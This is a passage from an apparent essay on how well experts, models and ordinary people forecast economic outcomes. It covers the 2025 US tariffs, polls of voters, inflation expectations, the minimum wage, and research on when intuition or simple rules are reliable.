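Importers paid much less than the announced rates. In September 2025 the average rate set by law was 27.4 per cent on Gopinath and Neiman's measure, but importers paid 14.1 per cent. Some goods were not charged because they were already at sea when the tariffs began. Some products and companies had exemptions, and some importers avoided the tariffs illegally. More firms also claimed the duty-free treatment that a trade agreement gives to Canadian and Mexican goods. Amiti and colleagues' measure of the legal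 rate allows for that agreement, which is probably one reason it peaked at only 16 per cent.

Trump also kept changing the rates. Erica York of the Tax Foundation counted more than 50 changes in his second term, according to Rainey. Agreements with Japan, the European Union and others capped many tariffs at about 15 per cent. Forecasts based on the rates of 2 April were therefore for a policy that the country never fully adopted.

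Importers also switched to suppliers subject to lower tariffs. Switching limits the price rise but still leaves importers worse off, since the old supplier was presumably the better choice before the tariff. The tariffs also do not directly tax services, which make up most consumer spending. Heavy investment in artificial intelligence supported growth at the same time, and may have hidden some of the tariffs' harm in the growth figures.

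Few of these causes count against the standard theory of tariffs. A model can correctly predict what a 20 per cent tariff will do and still give a bad forecast if importers end up paying 10 per cent. But people who relied on the forecasts in April 2025 needed a prediction of the whole outcome, including exemptions and political retreats, which most forecasters gave too little weight.

### What voters concluded

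In a September 2026 poll by Morning Consult for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, 74 per cent of Americans said the tariffs had raised prices, including 66 per cent of Republicans and 84 per cent of Democrats (Goddard 2026, *74% of Americans Say Trump's Tariffs Raised Prices*). A smaller majority, 53 per cent, said the tariffs had weakened the economy (Messinger 2026, *75% of Americans Say Tariffs Will Be Important to Their Vote*).

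Republicans seem to have changed their views more than Democrats. In *Less Than One Third of Americans View Tariffs Favorably*, Cousens and Seifert (2025) report that 67 per cent of all Americans but only 49 per cent of Republicans said in August 2025 that tariffs were raising costs. The two polls used different wording, so the 17-point rise among Republicans is only a rough estimate.

The researchers' price data support the majority's view, but people may not have detected the effect in the shops. A rise of less than 1 per cent is hard to notice among other price changes, and by the autumn the war with Iran had also made energy more expensive. Nearly three-quarters of voters had already predicted higher prices in April 2025, so many people were probably confirming what they expected.

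The parties are further apart when pollsters ask for an overall verdict. TerBush (2026), in *A majority of Americans say Trump's tariff policies will have mostly negative*, gives the results of a Pew Research Center survey from October:

| Expected effect of the tariffs on the country | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly positive | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| About equally positive and negative | 22% | 34% | 12% |
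| Mostly negative | 56% | 26% | 83% |

The gap between the parties is 18 points on whether tariffs raised prices and 57 points on whether their effects will be mostly negative.

In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Republicans lost both houses of Congress. The Associated Press surveyed roughly 100,000 voters, and about two-thirds said Trump's policies had added to inflation. Boak (2026) reports in *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* that voters from California to Mississippi broadly agreed that the tariffs had done more harm than good. About nine in ten called the cost of living a major or crucial factor in their vote, but we can't tell from their votes how much of their anger was about tariffs rather than petrol prices.

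### Supporting tariffs despite higher prices

If the Cato and Pew polls are both accurate, at least 40 per cent of Republicans think the tariffs raised prices but do not expect their effects to be mostly negative. In a 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 58 per cent of Republicans wanted higher tariffs even if prices rose, compared with 5 per cent of Democrats (cited in the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Trade War Keeps Cost-Conscious Americans on the Edge of Their Seats*).

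Someone who would willingly pay $105 for a $100 lamp to keep a factory open in Ohio values the factory more than the $5. That isn't an economic mistake, and an economist who would rather keep the $5 has different priorities.

Other supporters expect later economic gains to make up for higher prices. The Chicago Council reports that Republicans thought prices would rise at first but fall later, and that American workers would benefit. These forecasts can be tested, and the early evidence on factory jobs counts against them.

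In an early 2025 Hoover Institution survey, people who thought foreign companies or governments pay the tariffs were much more likely to support them. This factual mistake may produce support, or people who already support tariffs, perhaps out of loyalty to Trump, may choose to believe that they cost Americans nothing. Jo's trial fits the second explanation better, because research findings changed people's forecasts without much changing their support. Pollsters could learn more by asking supporters whether they would still want the tariffs if Americans paid the whole cost and no factory jobs came back.

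## Records of prediction by experts, models and ordinary people

The tariffs tested the predictions of the public and economists on only one policy, which the president kept changing. Other subjects, mostly outside trade, have longer records of experts and ordinary people making predictions about the same things.

### What happens when interest rates rise

*Subjective Models of the Macroeconomy* (Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues, 2021) reports surveys of about 6,500 American households and 1,500 experts, many of them academic economists. In the main survey, people predicted inflation and unemployment a year ahead, first if nothing unusual happened and then after a sudden change, such as a rise in interest rates. The difference between the two forecasts shows what each person thought the change would do. Everyone read the same facts about the change and about recent inflation and unemployment,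 so most of the disagreement probably came from different ideas about how the economy works.

The table gives the experts' most common answer in each case and the share of each group that chose it.

| Change | Experts' most common answer | Experts | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil costs $30 a barrel more | Inflation rises | 84% | 71% |
| | Unemployment rises | 65% | 62% |
| Government spends more on defence | Inflation rises | 80% | 55% |
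| | Unemployment falls | 80% | 43% |
| Interest rates rise by half a point | Inflation falls | about 70% | 30% |
| | Unemployment rises | 72% | 51% |
| Income taxes rise | Inflation falls | 68% | under half |
| | Unemployment rises | 69% | 55% |

Households and experts largely agreed about oil. But 57 per cent of households expected higher interest rates to raise inflation, and 51 per cent expected higher income taxes to do so, while most experts expected inflation to fall in both cases.

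The changes were hypothetical, so nobody can compare these answers with actual outcomes. The experts' average predictions were mostly close to published estimates, but this is weak evidence that they can forecast, because experts know that research.

In follow-up surveys, Andre and his co-authors asked people what they had been thinking about. Households were more likely than experts to think of firms passing on their borrowing costs to customers, while experts were more likely to think of people and firms spending less. When the researchers prompted some households to think about spending, those households predicted lower inflation. Apparently, many people can follow the experts' reasoning but don't think of it unprompted.

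*Monetary Policy According to Households* (Grigoli, Sandri and colleagues, 2026) found the same belief in a survey of 26,968 Americans in November 2024. In a smaller follow-up three months later, over 60 per cent said that higher interest rates raise prices. Their most common reasons were that firms raise prices to cover their borrowing costs and that credit becomes more expensive.

For a single firm with debts, this makes sense. Suppose a wholesaler sells $4 million of goods a year and owes $2 million at a variable rate. If rates rise by 1 percentage point, it pays $20,000 more in interest a year, and a price rise of 0.5 per cent would cover the cost. The owner can ignore the effect of her own loan on her customers' spending. But when rates rise for everyone, customers with debts have less to spend and others put off buying cars and houses, so many firms can't charge more without losing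 sales. Like the winemaker in Ricardo's example, the owner goes wrong only when she applies her own firm's reasoning to the whole economy.

In some economic models, firms' borrowing costs push prices up. In the data, inflation also often rises for some months after an increase in interest rates, a pattern economists call the price puzzle. One common explanation is that central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, so prices would have risen anyway.

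Some people who disagree with the textbook don't have the borrowing-cost theory in mind. In *Households' Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Piccolo, Russo and colleagues (2026) asked 1,318 Dutch people about a half-point change in interest rates. People with degrees were more likely to expect what the textbook predicts, while people without degrees more often gave answers that fitted no standard theory. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for income, sources of news, financial literacy and trust in institutions.

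Households can also misunderstand a rate rise and still respond as the central bank wants. Respondents in Grigoli and colleagues' study expected higher rates to raise inflation, and they planned to spend less when they expected more inflation. Higher rates would therefore reduce their spending.

### Forecasting inflation

Forecasts of inflation are easy to score. The University of Michigan asks American households every month how much they expect prices to rise over the next year, and the Blue Chip surveys collect forecasts from business economists.

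The economists predicted inflation better than the households between 1987 and early 2021, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Whose Inflation Expectations Best Predict Inflation?* But from 2012 to 2021, a fairly simple statistical model did about as well as the economists. It separates past inflation into a lasting trend and temporary noise, and predicts that the trend will continue. Its typical error was 1.04 percentage points and the economists' was 0.93, a difference that could be due to chance.

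The economists lost their lead when inflation took off after the pandemic. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) compares the average size of the errors in one-year forecasts, in percentage points:

| Forecasts made | Professional economists | Michigan households | New York Fed households |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2013 to February 2019 | 0.70 | 1.22 | 1.83 |
| April 2020 to December 2023 | 2.57 | 2.18 | 2.55 |

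Policymakers at the Federal Reserve did no better than outside economists. In December 2020 their median forecast for 2021 inflation, excluding food and energy, was 1.8 per cent, but the actual figure was 4.5 per cent.

Households might simply have been lucky, because they nearly always expect too much inflation, which makes their forecasts look good when inflation soars. Before the pandemic, the typical forecast was 1.1 points too high in the Michigan survey and 1.7 points too high in the New York Fed's. To check whether this bias explained households' success, the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's usual error from its later forecasts, and households were still more accurate. The correction made their forecasts worse while inflation was rising but better once it fell.

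Households' expectations also began to rise in early 2020, when inflation was still low and professionals were lowering their forecasts. This is evidence in the public's favour, but it comes from one unusual episode. The 45 monthly forecasts in the second row mostly cover the same surge, so they amount to far fewer than 45 independent tests.

Mitchell and Zaman (2023), in *The Distributional Predictive Content of Measures of Inflation Expectations*, found a similar pattern in data from 1986 to 2022. Professionals predicted ordinary inflation better, while households' answers were more useful for predicting unusually high inflation. Perhaps people pay more attention to prices when inflation is high. The finding helps in estimating the risk of a surge, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether households will do better next year.

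### The inflation scare of 2025

In the spring of 2025, after President Trump announced his new tariffs, households' inflation expectations jumped again. The Michigan figure rose from 5.0 per cent in March to 6.5 per cent in April, as CME Group, which runs financial exchanges, reported. The New York Fed's survey showed much less alarm, as Continuum Economics' *New York Fed survey shows slower U.S. inflation expectations in May* (2025) describes. Both sets of forecasts can now be compared with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS:

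| Month of forecast | Michigan households | New York Fed households | Actual inflation a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| May 2025 | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.2% |

The Michigan forecasts were more than 2 points too high, and they would have been further off without the war with Iran. Inflation was only 2.4 per cent in February 2026, before energy prices jumped. The New York households' April forecast was almost exactly right, partly because of the war, which they could not have foreseen.

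Two surveys of the same public gave very different forecasts. Their wording may be one reason, since Michigan asks how much "prices" will go up and the New York Fed asks about "the rate of inflation". Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2025) argued in *What's happening with inflation expectations?* that the Michigan survey correctly measured what people expected. If so, the public's inflation forecasts that spring were poor.

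Party loyalty also affects these answers. Kamdar, Ray and Ulate (2026), in *We Think That They Think*, confirmed that supporters of the president's party tend to expect less inflation than his opponents do. Democrats expected less than Republicans in 2023, under Joe Biden, and the gap reversed after Trump won the 2024 election. Different views of the two presidents' policies could explain some of this, but forecasts that depend so much on party are a poor guide to prices.

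Professional forecasters also changed their minds. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025), they predicted inflation at an annual rate of 3.0 per cent that quarter, down from the 3.5 per cent they had predicted three months earlier. They did not foresee the energy shock either. The Philadelphia Fed reports that their inflation forecast for the second quarter of 2026 rose from 2.7 to 6.0 per cent in three months.

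In *Is It 1978 All Over Again?*, a blog post of 1 April 2026, Coibion and Gorodnichenko wrote that the average American expected inflation of more than 6 per cent over the next year, while Federal Reserve officials expected less than 3 per cent. They said the average American was "probably right". The 12-month rate was 3.5 per cent in June, according to BLS, but the forecasts run until the spring of 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

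### Social scientists and social trends

Experts other than economists have also struggled to beat simple rules. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023) reports the results of the Forecasting Collaborative, which the psychologist Igor Grossmann and his colleagues organised in 2020. Teams of social scientists received past US data on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and predicted the figures for each of the next 12 months. Eighty-six teams took part in the first round, and 120 made forecasts with newer data six months later.

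On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as predicting that a figure would stay at its latest value or continue along a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams were more accurate if they had studied the particular subject, relied on past data and used simpler models.

The social scientists began forecasting in the first months of the pandemic, when it was difficult to predict anything. Many social attitudes also barely change in a year, so predicting no change is hard to beat. More importantly, they had to predict the combined result of many causes, which is harder than predicting the effect of one. A doctor may know that a drug lowers blood pressure without being able to predict a patient's blood pressure next March. The tariff forecasts of April 2025 were difficult for the same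 reason.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope tested knowledge of causes more directly in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018). They paid nearly 10,000 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes under varying incentives. Some workers earned more for each point, some earned money for charity, and others only heard how well previous workers had done. DellaVigna and Pope then showed 208 academic experts the results for three pay schemes and asked them to predict the average scores in 15 other versions. Students and online workers answered the same questions.

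The experts predicted the scores more accurately than the non-experts did, but online workers were about as good as the experts at ranking the incentives from least to most effective. For example, if three incentives produce 1,700, 1,900 and 2,100 points, a person who predicts 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 has ranked them correctly even though each prediction is 500 points too low.

Professors were no more accurate than less senior academics, and experts with more citations were no more accurate than those with fewer. A typical expert missed by about 169 points per version, but the average of all the experts' forecasts missed by about 94 and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual experts.

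### Tetlock's experts and the tournaments that followed

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His 284 experts, who included academics, government advisers and journalists, gave more than 80,000 probabilities. Typically, they estimated how likely it was that something such as a country's economic growth or political freedom would increase, decrease or stay about the same.

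The average expert predicted about as accurately as random guessing, and less accurately than simple rules that extended recent trends. Experts were no better on their own subjects than on others they followed in the news. They beat undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, so some knowledge helped, but further specialisation added little. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and those who appeared often in the media tended to be less accurate.

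Tetlock's later work gives a more hopeful picture of political forecasting than his earlier study, which people often cite as proof that political experts know nothing. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, and Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. It recruited thousands of volunteers to answer questions such as whether a particular leader would lose office by a certain date. The questions were precise enough to score, and most closed within a year.

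The tournament used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.3², or 0.09, if it happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. Lower scores are better, so confidence improves a forecaster's score only when it is justified.

Volunteers forecast better after about an hour of training in probability and when they worked in teams. The project put the best 2 per cent, the "superforecasters", in teams of their own. They continued to do well the next year, which shows that they were skilled and not just lucky. A person's job title is a poor guide to whether they have this skill.

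Most superforecasters were amateurs, but instead of relying on lay intuition, they looked up how often similar events had happened, compared different arguments and revised their forecasts in small steps as news came in. Their success does not show that anyone can predict politics five years ahead, which some of Tetlock's original questions required.

### The minimum wage

In the textbook competitive model, a minimum wage set above the market wage makes employers hire fewer people. When J. R. Kearl and his colleagues surveyed American economists in the 1970s, 90 per cent agreed, some with reservations, that a minimum wage raises unemployment among young and unskilled workers, but much of the public wanted a higher one.

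In 1994 David Card and Alan Krueger published a study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and in neighbouring Pennsylvania, which had not. Employment did not fall in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. David Neumark and William Wascher disputed the result using payroll records. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz and his colleagues examined 138 state minimum-wage increases and found that the number of low-wage jobs stayed about the same over the five years after each increase. A 2022 review by Neumark and Peter Shirley found that most American studies estimate some job losses, especially among teenagers and less-educated workers.

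The research as a whole suggests that moderate increases in the minimum wage eliminate few jobs. This conflicts more with the simple model than with earlier measurements. A 1982 review by Charles Brown and his colleagues had already estimated that a 10 per cent rise in the minimum wage cut teenage employment by only 1 to 3 per cent. Economists who predicted large losses were relying more on the theory than on the data.

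A different model can explain why a minimum wage may cause few or no job losses. Suppose a restaurant employs ten people at $10 an hour, and each adds $15 an hour to its income. To attract an eleventh person it must offer $11, and it would then have to pay the other ten $11 as well. Its hourly wage bill would rise from $100 to $121, so the eleventh worker would cost $21 and bring in $15. If the law sets a minimum of $11, the restaurant has to pay the first ten that much anyway, so the eleventh costs only $11 and the restaurant hires them. But a minimum of $16 would make every worker unprofitable.

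Few supporters of the minimum wage had this model in mind, and many may have wanted fairer pay whatever happened to jobs. A Bloomberg poll from March 2014 helps to separate preferences from predictions. In it, 69 per cent of Americans favoured raising the minimum wage to $10.10. When interviewers said that this would raise incomes for 16.5 million people but eliminate 500,000 jobs, 57 per cent called the trade-off unacceptable. So at least 26 per cent supported the increase but rejected the trade-off. Their support seems to have depended on an expectation, perhaps unexamined, that few people would lose their jobs. Another 34 per cent accepted the trade-off, so the prediction mattered less to them.

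The people who expected moderate minimum wages to cause few job losses were closer to the truth than the simple model was, but that does not show insight. Someone with insight should be able to tell when an employer will absorb a cost and when it will not. The same intuition leads many people to expect landlords simply to accept lower rents under rent control, but it did badly in San Francisco. Rebecca Diamond and her colleagues found in 2019 that landlords affected by an expansion of rent control there cut the supply of rental housing by 15 per cent, partly by converting or redeveloping their buildings.

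Economists eventually responded to the evidence. In 2013 the University of Chicago's panel of economists considered whether a $9 federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and most of the rest were uncertain.

### Why a crowd can be wrong together

Random mistakes cancel out in an average but shared ones do not, which is why Caplan worried about a bias that most voters have in common. If *b* is the shared bias, *s* the typical size of each person's own random error and *n* the number of people, the typical error of their average is:

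√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

If individual errors are typically 6 points, the average of a larger group has these errors:

| Number of people | No shared bias | Shared bias of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

Increasing the number of people from 100 to 10,000 makes their average prediction ten times as accurate if they share no bias, but hardly improves it if they share a bias of 2 points.

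Grigoli and colleagues' respondents thought on average that prices had risen by 6.5 per cent over the previous year, when the true figure was 2.1 per cent. With nearly 27,000 respondents and individual errors of around 6 points, chance would move the average by only about 0.04 points. Almost all of the 4.4-point error must therefore have been shared across respondents, so asking more people would not have helped. People may notice rising prices more than stable ones, or may still have been thinking of the high inflation of 2022.

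Combining forecasts from groups with different biases can improve accuracy, because one group's error may offset the other's. If households forecast 5 per cent inflation, professionals forecast 2 per cent and the true figure is 4, the average of 3.5 is closer than either forecast. Mitchell and Zaman found that the groups' expectations predicted inflation best when combined.

The simple average of several people's forecasts is sometimes too cautious. Suppose three people start by thinking an event has an even chance, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70 per cent. Together the three pieces justify an estimate of about 93 per cent, but the average is still 70. If all three had read the same newspaper article instead, 70 per cent would be right. The Good Judgment Project corrected for excessive caution by pushing its volunteers' average forecasts closer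 to 0 or 100 per cent.

Experts often rely on the same evidence. In 2021 the Federal Reserve's policymakers and two panels of professional forecasters made very similar predictions, and all badly underestimated inflation. The Chicago Fed notes that policymakers and professionals tend to use similar frameworks, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The same was true when 90 per cent of economists agreed about the minimum wage, since most of them had learned the same model.

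## Conditions under which intuition is reliable

Forecasting records show who was right in the past, but anyone deciding whom to trust today needs signs available before the outcome. Psychologists have looked for such signs mainly by studying professionals who make quick judgements, such as nurses, firefighters and stock pickers.

### What two opponents agreed on

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Gary Klein studied experienced people whose intuitions served them well. The two psychologists worked together for several years, expecting to disagree, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that they agreed on most of the important questions.

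Klein studied the commanders of firefighting crews. They usually thought of only one plan, although he had expected them to choose between two. They recognised the kind of fire, imagined how an obvious response would play out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. Other researchers studied nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew, but by asking detailed questions about particular babies, the researchers identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature.

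As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein explain both cases by treating skilled intuition as recognition. A person notices a cue and recalls what followed it on earlier occasions. This works only if the environment has high validity, meaning a stable link between observable cues and the outcomes that follow. The person also needs long practice with quick, clear feedback.

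A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Public information about a company is much less useful for predicting its share price, because if it showed that the price was going to rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. High validity does not require certainty, since a good poker player loses many hands but still gains over time by making better bets.

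Skill in one task may not extend to a similar one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will prosper but bad at judging whether its shares are too cheap. Similarly, Sir James Goldsmith's success as a financier gave readers of *The Trap* little evidence of whether he understood how trade affects wages.

Confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half the students tested at leading American universities said that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. The wrong answer comes to mind at once and feels right. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report that when people are 90 per cent confident in a prediction, they are typically right only about 70 per cent of the time. People tend to feel confident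 when their information fits together well, even if they have little of it. Engineers and weather forecasters seem to judge their own accuracy better, perhaps because their mistakes are obvious and have consequences for them.

It can be hard to tell in advance whether an environment is valid. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting is impossible, largely because Tetlock's experts did so badly. But if every expert failure counts as proof that the environment is unpredictable, no evidence could contradict the theory. Their argument about shares is better because it gives a separate reason to expect useful cues to be scarce. Later forecasting tournaments found considerable skill, at least over shorter periods.

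### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is prompt and accurate, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), he argues that the quality of an intuition depends heavily on whether a kind or a wicked environment produced it.

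An extreme case is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues and predicted who would develop the disease, and his predictions kept coming true because his unwashed hands were spreading it.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) gives a more ordinary example about hiring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager tests 200 applicants, hires the 100 with the highest scores and gives each of them an excellent mentor. Ninety do well, so she concludes that the test works. But suppose 90 of the 100 rejected applicants would also have done well with the same mentors. The test is then worthless, and she cannot discover this because she never sees the rejected applicants at work. Hiring another thousand people in the same way would only make her more confident.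 To find out whether the test works, she would have to hire some low scorers and give them mentors too.

Similarly, a government that protects a steelworks with a tariff can see that the steelworks is still open, but not whether it would have survived without the tariff. It also cannot see the jobs that carmakers and builders would have created if steel had been cheaper. After twenty years of such experience, a minister could become convinced that tariffs create jobs, whether or not they do.

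### The case for simple rules

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, defends quick judgement in a different way. He argues that a simple rule can predict better than a complex model because it ignores information. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He does not need to know the ball's speed or spin, or the strength of the wind.

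Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, explain the advantage by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

When many forecasters apply the same method to different samples of past data, bias is the gap between their average forecast and the correct one. Variance is how widely their forecasts scatter around that average, and noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A simple rule may be slightly wrong on average but give nearly the same answer whatever the sample, whereas a flexible model may be right on average but far off for any one forecaster.

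Suppose a simple rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, while a flexible model has no bias and a variance of 9. Before noise, the rule's error is 5 and the model's is 9. If variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, more data reverses the result:

| Amount of data | Simple rule | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Twice as much | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 |
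| Four times as much | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 |

The rule also loses if its bias is large. With a bias of 3 instead of 2, its error on the original sample would be 10.

Flexible models have high variance because they fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns. Gigerenzer and Brighton took London's daily temperatures in 2000, drew random samples of 30 days and fitted curves of increasing complexity. The more complex the curve, the better it matched the sampled days. But the simplest and most complex curves both predicted the other days badly, and a fairly simple curve did best. A model's success in explaining the past is therefore weak evidence that it can predict.

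They also describe tests on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago schools had the higher dropout rate. One rule, called take-the-best, checks the most reliable clue first and stops as soon as a clue favours one answer over the other. It used an average of 2.4 clues per question, while multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known cases better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new ones.

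These results offer only limited support for lay intuition, because the researchers supplied the clues and take-the-best requires past cases to rank them by reliability. Someone guessing about an unfamiliar subject has no such ranking. Simplicity also reduces variance but does not reduce bias. The simple rule that every imported shirt eliminates an American job gives consistent answers, but if it leaves out most of what matters, they will be consistently wrong.

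### Dividing money equally

The best-known comparison of a simple rule with a complex model comes from investing. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose the best mix of investments, given their expected returns, their risks and how closely they move together. The simple alternative is to divide the money equally among them. Collins's *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* recounts a story Gigerenzer likes to tell, that Markowitz split his own retirement savings 50-50 to avoid feeling stupid later.

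DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of data. For each month, the models chose a portfolio using only the previous ten years of returns. One measure of success was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe asset divided by the typical size of its ups and downs. These are the monthly ratios for a set of American stock-market sectors:

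| Method | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Markowitz's method, with hindsight | 0.38 |
| Equal division | 0.19 |
| Markowitz's method, using only past data | 0.08 |

With perfect information, Markowitz's method would have done twice as well as equal division, but with estimates from past data it did less than half as well. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal division across the seven datasets.

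The method does badly because it bets heavily on small differences in estimated returns, even when those differences are errors. Suppose two shares both have an expected return of 8 per cent and the same risk, and move almost exactly together. The best choice is to put half the money in each. But an investor with $1,000 who wrongly estimates the first share's return at 9 per cent and follows the method will buy $6,350 of it, paying for most of that by selling $5,350 of borrowed shares in the second.

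DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's basic method would need more than 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat equal division among 25 investments. Yuan and Zhou (2023) derived a similar figure from theory in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, but they assumed that equal division achieves 85 per cent of the best possible Sharpe ratio. If it achieved only half, their formula would give about 430 months, or 36 years. The 250-year figure therefore applies only when equal division is already close to the best choice.

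Critics also object to the way the test estimated future returns. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, argue that short samples of recent returns often produce expectations that no sensible investor would hold. In February 2009, for example, the average return on large American shares over the previous five years was negative, while bonds had returned about 3 per cent. Estimates based on those figures would imply that shares were both riskier and lower-returning than bonds. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually performed better when they used longer histories, or even invented but plausible expectations. DeMiguel and colleagues, however, had reported little change when they let the history grow each month instead of dropping the oldest data.

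Researchers still disagree about whether complex methods of choosing a portfolio are better than simple ones. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain a lot from optimising. Collins cites other research suggesting that much of the reported advantage of complex methods comes from researchers trying many methods and publishing the successful ones. He no longer says that the original study establishes a need for centuries of data, but he does not think anyone has clearly shown that the complex methods are better.

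Both sides' results fit the split between bias and variance. DeMiguel and colleagues themselves expect optimising to outperform equal weighting when the data cover a long period, when there are few investments, and when the best portfolio is much better than an equally weighted one. A long history helps only if old data remain a good guide to the future.

### Putting formal models to the same tests

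Formulas usually match or beat professional judgement where there are many similar cases. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas did better in 63 of them and people in 8, with no clear difference in the other 65. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In one study, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality test, and a researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how he or she weighed the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people often judge the same evidence differently on different days.

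Lenders now use formulas to decide who gets a personal loan. They can check these formulas against many borrowers who did or did not repay. Kahneman and Klein say that such a formula needs the right list of variables, an outcome that can be measured reliably and a body of similar cases. It must also be worth the cost, and conditions must be unlikely to change enough to make it obsolete.

A model of a nationwide tariff meets few of these requirements. Large tariff changes are rare and differ from one another, and economists never see what would have happened without them. A trade economist may therefore use a model for decades and get less useful feedback about its overall predictions than a loan officer gets in a month.

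Without such feedback, people can easily mistake a model's logical consistency for evidence that it is right. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently from the stars to human behaviour without predicting anything. The trade models of the 1990s were also consistent, but they usually assumed that workers could move easily, which proved false in towns that competed with Chinese imports.

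Models also become less reliable outside the range where they have been tested. Hogarth and colleagues warn of the same problem in human learning, when people who have seen only part of a range have to predict the rest. The models that underestimated trade under the North American Free Trade Agreement had this problem, and so do estimates of the cost of ending all trade.

Economists can reduce these problems by testing parts of a model separately. The price studies of the 2025 tariffs, for example, give good reason to trust a model's estimate of a tariff's effect on lamp prices, but much less reason to trust its estimate of total employment, which also depends on interest rates, wages and retaliation.

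Intuition can sometimes catch a model's mistakes. Hogarth imagines a shopper whose supermarket bill comes to $2,376.53 when she expected about $100. Her guess is imprecise, but good enough to show that someone probably misplaced a decimal point. Careful calculation is usually more accurate than guessing, but one slip can make the answer absurdly wrong. The shopper's guess is useful because she has paid hundreds of similar bills. An ordinary voter has no such experience of how a tariff affects national income, so their surprise at a trade model's result is weaker evidence of a mistake.

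### Four questions for a shopkeeper

Four questions help determine how far to trust a judgement. The table applies them to a hypothetical small-town shopkeeper's judgements about how many loaves of bread to order for tomorrow and whether a new tariff will raise national employment.

| Question | Tomorrow's bread sales | The tariff and national employment |
|---|---|---|
| Does she see the outcome, soon and often? | Yes, every evening | Only in news reports, months or years later |
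| Can she see what would have happened otherwise? | Partly, by changing her order or her price and comparing weeks | No |
| Do other people's responses matter? | A little, and she soon notices if a rival cuts prices | A great deal, and most of them happen far away |
| Has she tested her method on cases like this one? | Yes, on thousands of days | No |

Her judgement about bread deserves considerable trust, but her experience can still mislead her. Suppose customers want 30 loaves on half the days and 50 on the other half, and she always orders 40. She sells 30 on the quiet days and 40 on the busy ones, an average of 35, although average demand is 40. The ten customers who leave without bread on a busy day do not appear in her sales figures. She can correct this cheaply by ordering 60 loaves a day for a week and counting how many are left.

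She has no such experiment for the tariff. If the local shirt factory closes because of imports, she sees her sales fall and may rightly conclude that the town is poorer. But she does not see what happens in other towns. If she assumes the whole country is like her town, she is predicting far outside her experience, even if she has run the shop for thirty years.

An economist with a model doesn't see the counterfactual either, and also gets slow and infrequent feedback. The model's main advantage is on the third question, because it can include how workers, shoppers and foreign buyers respond to one another. That advantage depends on its assumptions about those responses, and the shopkeeper may be able to check one of them. A year after the factory closes, she probably knows which customers have found work and which are still buying the cheapest loaf.
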